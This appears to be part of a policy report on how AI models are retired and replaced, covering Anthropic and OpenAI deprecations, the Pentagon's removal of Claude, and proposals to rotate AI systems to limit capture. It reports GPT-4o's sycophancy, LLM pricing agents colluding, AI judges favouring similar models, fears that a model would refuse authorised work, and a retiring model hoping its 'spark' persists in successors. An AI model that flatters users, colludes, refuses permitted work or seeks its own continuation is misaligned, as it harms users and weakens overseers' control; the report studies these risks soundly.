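So far, AI developers have often replaced their models, though no law required it. Between November 2024 and November 2026, Anthropic retired 20 versions of Claude. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave capture as a reason for the retirements described here, and the Pentagon dropped Claude during a dispute with Anthropic. These cases are therefore mainly useful as evidence of what makes an AI system hard to remove and how burdensome it is to replace one.

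### A year or two in service

The table uses the retirement dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, as the page stood on 3 December 2026.

| Model | Released | Retired | Time in service | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 months | 60 days |
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | January 2026 | 22 months | 189 days |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 months | 114 days |
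| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 months | 62 days |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 months | 61 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 months | 61 days |

Anthropic says it retires models to free up capacity for new ones. It generally promises to keep a model for at least a year, after which it can retire the model at any time with 60 days' notice. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, passed its first anniversary in October 2026 and was still in service in December. Unlike a term limit, this promise sets a minimum time in service rather than a maximum, and the developer keeps control of the timing.

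Requests to an Anthropic model fail once its retirement date arrives, so customers cannot keep using it by ignoring the notice. These dates apply only to platforms that Anthropic runs. Amazon Bedrock, for example, sets its own dates, so a model can be retired on one platform and still work on another.

Anthropic unsurprisingly recommends only its own Claude models as replacements, and short notice probably gives them an advantage over rivals' models. Suppose a bank needs four months to test a rival's model and six weeks to test the next Claude. With 60 days' notice, it can finish testing only the Claude model in time, unless it started testing the rival's before Anthropic announced the retirement.

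OpenAI gave less notice to ChatGPT app users. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would remove four models from the app on 13 February, just over two weeks later. It also removed GPT-5 on 13 February, about six months after its release. OpenAI made no changes at that time for businesses that connect their own software to its models. This seems sensible, because app users can switch models in a moment, while a business may have to rewrite and test its software.

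### The users who kept GPT-4o

One of the four models was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already removed from ChatGPT once, when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. The company restored it within days, after many users complained. OpenAI (2026) says some paying users wanted more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to another model, and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Engadget's *OpenAI has officially retired the controversial GPT-4o model* describes users mourning the loss of their AI boyfriends. Some asked OpenAI to open-source GPT-4o. Publishing the weights would have let anyone with suitable computers keep a copy running, so OpenAI could not have retired the model later.

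Users delayed GPT-4o's retirement by about six months, even though a newer model was ready. This is a mild form of entrenchment. The users could not force OpenAI to act, but OpenAI had a commercial reason to satisfy paying customers. These users' influence seems to have weakened as other people stopped using GPT-4o.

The 0.1% figure may make the remaining attachment look smaller than it was. It comes from the company that wanted to retire the model, and many people never change an app's default settings. Also, if 500 million people used ChatGPT on a given day, 0.1% would be half a million people.

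OpenAI says the complaints also directly shaped GPT-4o's successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered more personality and let users adjust the model's warmth. These changes may simply have made the models better products. But critics considered GPT-4o dangerously sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and several wrongful-death lawsuits against OpenAI mention the model. People who enjoy flattery may be poor judges of whether a model should keep flattering them, so a developer that relies on their complaints to design the next model could pass on the sycophancy along with the qualities people liked.

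### Claude Opus 3 after retirement

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat service and to software developers who request it. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company chose this model partly because many users and researchers were fond of its character. Anthropic has not promised to do the same for every model. Attachment therefore helped keep this model available too, although Anthropic offered access as part of the retirement rather than reversing a withdrawal.

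Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process. In this process, staff interview a model about its development and use, record any preferences about future models, and store the answers with its weights. Anthropic does not promise to act on these preferences, but it has sometimes done so. Claude Sonnet 3.6's answers included requests for a standard interview procedure and more help for users who have to change models, and Anthropic provided both. After Opus 3's interview, Anthropic gave the model a newsletter and planned to publish its essays weekly for at least three months. Staff would review the essays but not edit them. Anthropic takes these steps because it hopes to reduce resistance to replacement and because it is unsure whether models have interests that matter morally.

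The interviews could also give a retiring model some influence over its successors. In its interview, Opus 3 said it hoped its "spark" would endure in future models. This influence is very weak while Anthropic can ignore the answers. If developers began training new models to satisfy the old ones' stated preferences, a captured model would have an official way to pass on its loyalties.

### Why retirement is not like death

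A developer that has kept a retired model's weights can put the same model back to work, with the same abilities and faults, in as many posts as it likes, whereas Cosimo de' Medici's supporters could only replace him after he died.

This lets the developer bring back the old model if the new one turns out to be worse, so the developer has less reason to delay a replacement that might go wrong. Dixon and Landau similarly argued that presidents may leave more willingly if they can run again later.

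Stored weights can also help investigators. Suppose a bank discovers in 2028 that the model it used in 2026 approved a money launderer's payments. If the developer cooperates, investigators could run the same payments through the old model, changing the wording a little each time, to find out what led it to approve them. A retired human inspector might have forgotten the case or might lie about it.

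If a captured model is retired but its weights are kept, anyone who benefited from it has a reason to ask for it back. Some Philippine politicians returned to their old seats after a relative filled in for a term, and a retired model could be brought back in much the same way. Deleting every copy would prevent this but would also destroy evidence. It would be better to keep the weights for investigators and bar the model from its old job.

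### How the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic

The Pentagon's removal of Claude is the best-documented case of a large customer dropping a model it relied on. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and it was the first model of its kind on the military's classified networks. Analysts also used it through Maven Smart System, a platform run by Palantir that helps the military organise intelligence and identify targets.

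In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not insert itself into the chain of command by restricting lawful uses of an important tool. Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) reports that the Pentagon also thought it unworkable to argue about individual cases with a private company, since it is often unclear what counts as mass surveillance or an autonomous weapon.

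Anthropic replied that its two exceptions covered broad areas of use and did not interfere with operational decisions. It said it had never objected to a particular military operation. In its view, Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and existing law did not account for how much surveillance AI makes possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

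Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to accept his terms. When it refused, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, with six months for the military to phase them out. Hegseth announced that he was labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would also restrict military contractors' use of Claude. The government normally applies this label to companies tied to foreign adversaries.

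Reports give different dates for the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk because it happened in stages. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March and Anthropic received notice the next day. The Pentagon announced the designation on 5 March, according to *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026). On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by 2 September.

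### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged him in two courts. In one of them, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in August (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising the government's views on AI. The government had conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

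Judge Lin also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. A government's control over when it replaces a supplier is less worrying than its control over when judges retire, because a supplier's job is not to restrain the government.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered authorised. They accepted that Anthropic might have good intentions, but held that the law did not require a bad motive.

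The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version of Claude after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November.

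The Pentagon worried that Claude would follow its developer's policy instead of its user's instructions, which resembles a fear of capture. But Anthropic had stated its two restrictions openly in a contract, whereas a captured official usually hides whom he serves. Changing suppliers would not remove the risk, because any developer could train a model to refuse certain work. OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon within hours of the February order, and later added limits on surveillance to the agreement.

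### Seven months to remove Claude

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* cites a source close to Palantir who said that exchanging one model for another was simple. The work built around Claude was harder to replace. According to a Reuters report in Air Force Times, Palantir had used Anthropic's coding tool to build parts of Maven and would have to rebuild some of its software. The head of one government contractor estimated that certifying a replacement system for military use could take 12 to 18 months. On 17 March the Pentagon's AI chief said it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products in use in Iran operations.

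Many staff did not want to change. Some delayed because they were still using Claude to automate their work. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle. Others complied and went back to doing some of Claude's tasks by hand in Excel. Some of these people spoke anonymously, and those who were unhappy with the change may have been more willing to talk to a reporter.

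Staff also had to learn how the new models go wrong. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, worried that people might trust the new systems too readily at first. Experience had made Claude safer to use because they knew where to look for its mistakes, but its replacement would make different ones, so that experience could mislead them.

By September about 90% of the work had moved, according to Emil Michael, the senior official who had led the negotiations with Anthropic. He also said in Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that Maven had switched months earlier. On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, about a month after its own deadline.

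The BBC's report, republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, conflicts with Michael's account. Several people told the BBC that Claude was embedded in Maven and that the military had still been using it the week before, including in operations against Iran. Michael had a reason to make the change sound smooth. The BBC's sources included contractors and former officials who may not have known how far the change had gone. Both accounts could be partly right if most of Maven had switched early but some teams had not.

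Some use of Claude may have continued after October. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael telling CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities" or supply chain work, which does not rule out other uses.

The Pentagon removed Claude from most of its work much faster than the 12 to 18 months the contractor had suggested. The estimate may have been too high, or officials may have approved the replacements unusually quickly. Staff also had a strong reason to comply. One official said nobody wanted to "end their career over this". A bank that had to satisfy an outside regulator might find it harder to move so fast.

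It is unclear how much the quick change affected the quality of the work. Michael said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. But a contractor told Reuters that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. These are opinions from people on different sides of the argument, and neither is a measurement of the work before and after the change.

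Michael conceded that relying on one model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute, and the Pentagon now uses models from several developers. Lockheed Martin, a large defence contractor, expected little disruption from losing Claude because it did not depend on a single supplier for any part of its work. Keeping a second model tested and ready costs money but makes the first one much easier to remove.

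Using several models does not make Palantir easier to replace, because analysts still reach them through its Maven platform. Palantir may become more important as the models change, since each change gives it more experience fitting a new one into military work.

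## Scheduled rotation of AI systems in sensitive roles

The Pentagon dropped Claude because of a dispute with its developer, and developers usually retire models to make room for new ones. An organisation could also replace its AI systems on a fixed schedule to guard against capture, much as a customs service rotates its officers. Several researchers have proposed something like this, but none of the proposals below is based on an experiment that rotated AI systems and measured the effect on capture.

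### The proposals so far

Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) make the most direct proposal in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*. They list ways human institutions have fought collusion and suggest a counterpart to each for groups of AI agents. The counterpart to staff rotation would be to change an agent's model version, the agents it deals with, or the systems that oversee it. They also suggest regularly adding new agents and retiring weak ones, so that a group is less likely to settle into collusion. They describe their work as mainly conceptual and leave the experiments to others.

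Other proposals would make an AI system's authority expire. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, worry that governments will keep systems they introduced in a crisis, such as contact-tracing apps or expanded predictive policing. They recommend sunset clauses, which would end these systems automatically, and independent boards that could withdraw permission sooner. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a doctoral thesis on how cities use AI to assess and design public space, includes sunset clauses among its rules for city contracts. Mushkani thinks a city should periodically re-commission its AI systems, as it does its streets.

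An earlier article in VentureBeat described a proposal to give models expiry dates. The proposal was meant to address drift, the loss of accuracy as a model's training data goes out of date, rather than capture. According to the article, an algorithm's errors led the property company Zillow to overvalue houses it bought in late 2021 by more than $500 million.

### Six things to rotate

Replacing an AI system can mean changing any of six things, and each change would cut something different.

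| What changes | Closest human practice | What it could cut | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| The running copy | Compulsory leave | Influence built up during one long session | Every weakness of the model |
| The memory | A handover file without the old auditor's opinions | Misplaced trust recorded in old notes | The model and its instructions |
| The model version | A new audit partner | Weaknesses peculiar to the old version | The developer's interests and methods |
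| The developer | A new audit firm | The developer's hold on the customer | Weaknesses that most models share |
| The instructions | New audit tests | What outsiders have learned about the criteria | Whoever writes the instructions |
| The human supervisors | Staff rotation | Friendships, bribery and habit | The AI system |

Every copy of an AI system has the same weaknesses, so restarting one does not remove them. Organizations may still be tempted to rely on restarts alone, because a restart takes seconds and switching to another developer's system can take months.

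*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish et al., 2024) found that small, seemingly harmless changes to the wording of AI pricing agents' instructions substantially changed how far the agents raised prices above the competitive level. An official who writes the instructions for a city's AI system may therefore have more influence over its decisions than the company that built it, and will keep that influence when the city buys a new model.

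### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Changing the model or the developer helps only if the successor is independent of the system it replaces. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested the independence of models on two large sets of multiple-choice answers by counting how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

In the first set, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When both models in a pair were wrong, the average pair chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. In the second set, which had 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average pair agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random guessing.

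Having the same developer added only about 2 percentage points to agreement in the first set and 7 in the second. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed more often than two average models, by about 13 points in the first set and 5 in the second. A city that always buys the best model available may therefore get much the same mistakes after switching developers.

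Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. If two models agree on a share A of questions, and independent models of the same accuracy would agree on a share E, their similarity is

(A − E)/(1 − E)

The score is 0 if the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 if they always agree. For example, if E is 60% and A is 80%, the score is 0.5. The full version also accounts for how confident each model is in each answer. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

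Forecasts show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and finds correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell exactly together. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and describes the three models as "a single oracle with noise". Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody expected makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

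These studies mostly used models from 2024 or earlier, and none looked at models that someone was trying to deceive. Two models may both get a date wrong without sharing the weakness that a dishonest contractor has found in one of them. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a new developer's model is free of the old model's weaknesses.

### Variety among pricing agents

Some kinds of variety can also make collusion harder. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI sellers set prices in a simulated market for up to 1,000 rounds, with ten runs for each combination of sellers. Full competition between two sellers would have led to a price of about $1.47, and a monopolist would have charged about $1.92. Two copies of the same language model, both told to value future profits, settled at $1.80 on average.

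| Two sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Identical language models, both patient | 22% |
| One patient, one told to care only about immediate profit | 10% |
| One with less access to its rival's past prices | 7% |
| A language model and a simpler program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A language model and a simpler program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |

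Pairing a larger model with a smaller one hardly lowered the price, although the two took more than twice as long to settle. The larger model tended to set a high price and the smaller one followed. Differences in goals, information or kind of program lowered it much more. This suggests that a customer gets little variety from moving up to the next size of the same kind of model.

Idowu and colleagues cite an earlier version of this study in support of rotation, but Keppo and colleagues varied which agents played together and never replaced one partway through a game. Their result supports using a mixture of systems at one time, and we can only guess whether using them in turn would work as well.

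### A system that screens bids

Suppose a city invites bids for road repairs. An AI system checks each bid against the requirements and scores it, and officials rarely pick a bid with a low score. A paving contractor might gain an unfair advantage if it discovers that the model overrates a certain kind of bid, if the system's notes overstate the quality of its past work, or if a friendly official writes a requirement that only this contractor can meet.

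The inheritance formula from the inspector model can estimate how rotation would affect the first problem. All the inputs are assumptions. The contractor takes five years on average to find a usable weakness, a rate of 0.2 a year, and nobody at the city notices. The inheritance, q, is the probability that the weakness survives a replacement. It is 0.8 for an upgrade to the same developer's next model and 0.4 for a change of developer.

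With yearly upgrades, the chance that the contractor finds a weakness in a model that starts without one is p = 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 0.18. The share of models that start out captured is then

s = 0.8 × 0.18/(1 − 0.8 × 0.82) = 0.42

The total rises to 47% when we add the time after the contractor succeeds partway through a year. The table shows the same calculation for other schedules.

| Schedule | Time captured |
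|---|---|
| Same developer, new model every year | 47% |
| New developer every third year, no upgrades in between | 42% |
| New model every year, from a new developer every third year | 32% |
| New developer every year | 19% |
| New developer every year, if q is 0.7 instead of 0.4 | 36% |

Under these assumptions, changing developers every three years does slightly better than upgrading every year, with a third as many handovers. Doing both is better still. Changing developers every year would be best, but a city could hardly choose a new system, test it and retrain its staff that often.

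The last row shows how much depends on q. Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer had a small effect, which suggests that the real gap between an upgrade and a change of developer could be narrower than 0.8 against 0.4. But a model and its direct successor may be much more alike than two typical models from one company. Kim and colleagues also found that two closely related Meta models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong.

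Changing the model would not remove the official's tailor-made requirement. The city would copy it into the new system's instructions, so q would be 1 whoever built the model. The flattering notes would also remain unless someone checked or deleted them. When a city rotates models, it should therefore also have someone new review the instructions and the notes.

### Objections to rotating AI systems

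A new model may have faults that nobody has found yet, and in a sensitive role these could do more harm than capture would. Idowu and colleagues suggest introducing AI systems in stages, first in simulations, then in limited trials and then in full use. The city could try a new model on old tenders that people have already checked, and then on small contracts. This would catch common faults but probably miss rare ones, so a city that would suffer badly from a rare fault should replace its models less often.

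The outgoing model should not help mark these tests, even if the new one comes from a rival developer, because AI judges' bias extends beyond models from their own family. Goel and colleagues tested nine judges, and all nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for accuracy.

Another objection to rotation is that staff lose a system whose faults they have learned to spot, as happened when the Pentagon removed Claude. But dishonest contractors who have been learning about the system also have to start again. The city can keep some of its knowledge by recording the old model's faults and testing the new one for them.

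A rotation scheme may have too few developers to choose from. When the EU made large companies change auditors, most of them swapped one Big Four firm for another. Even so, three suitable developers would be enough for a basic scheme. Each could serve for three years and then sit out for six, by which time it would presumably offer a very different model. This would stop any one developer from becoming irreplaceable, though it would do less about weaknesses that all three share.

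A developer could also technically comply with a rotation rule by changing its model slightly and renaming it. Idowu and colleagues raise this problem for penalties, where a developer might replace a banned "Model A" with a "Model A.1" that differs by 1%. The best answer is probably to define a new model by its behaviour. A city could measure how often the old and new models make the same mistakes on past bids, and refuse to count the new one as a replacement if the overlap is too large. The cut-off would be hard to choose, because even models from different developers make many of the same mistakes.

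Finally, whoever controls the timing can abuse it. A developer that can retire a model at 60 days' notice can force a change when the city is least ready to consider a rival. Andre Fu, a researcher quoted by VentureBeat, asked why a model's creator should set its expiry date. A mayor might also, just before a large tender, replace a system that keeps giving his friends low scores. The city could reduce both risks by fixing the dates in the contract, requiring longer notice from the developer and forbidding changes while a tender is open. An auditor whom the mayor cannot dismiss could approve any exceptions.

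### Other ways to get the same protection

Expiring authority takes less work than rotation because the same system can carry on if someone renews its permission. It works well against entrenchment, since the system loses its role unless somebody acts to keep it. It works less well against hidden capture, because the person renewing the permission sees nothing wrong. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the further difficulty of deciding how often to renew an AI agent's permissions. If renewals come too often, people tire of them and grant broad standing approval, but if they come too rarely, the agent keeps permissions it should have lost.

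Authority can also end after a particular event rather than on a set date. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes certificates that can lapse after a serious incident, or when a system changes beyond its approved scope. Such certificates would deal with some cases of Model A.1, but unlike rotation, they depend on somebody noticing the problem.

A city could instead run two systems at once and accept only bids that both approve. If each were captured 19% of the time, independently, both would be captured less than 4% of the time. But they are unlikely to be independent, and two systems with the same blind spots may also reject the same honest bidders. Kim and colleagues simulated this problem in hiring, with each firm interviewing the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. With 20 firms using a variety of models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with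 0.3% if the rankings had been random and unrelated. Some of those applicants were no doubt unsuitable, but every city could reject the same small builder in much the same way. Pairing a language model with a simple statistical check on prices might give more independence than pairing two language models.

Random assignment works better than scheduled rotation if the main worry is a contractor who has learned to exploit one system. The city could keep three developers' systems ready and draw one at random for each tender. The weakness would then help the contractor in only about a third of tenders, and there would be no rotation date to wait for. All bids for the same contract should go to the same system, so that they face the same standard. The city would have to pay to keep three systems tested. It would also have to protect the draw from its own computer staff, since such staff seem to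 have been the weak point in Madagascar's customs service.

Human reviewers may catch mistakes that most models share, but only if they judge independently. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe a British system for detecting welfare fraud that wrongly flagged about 200,000 legitimate claims. Claimants had no meaningful way to contest the result, because front-line staff relied on the system too. Reviewers in the procurement office would be more useful if they scored a random sample of bids before seeing the system's scores. Reviewers could also take bribes or favor a contractor in the hope of a job, so the city would still need to rotate them and restrict where they can work next.
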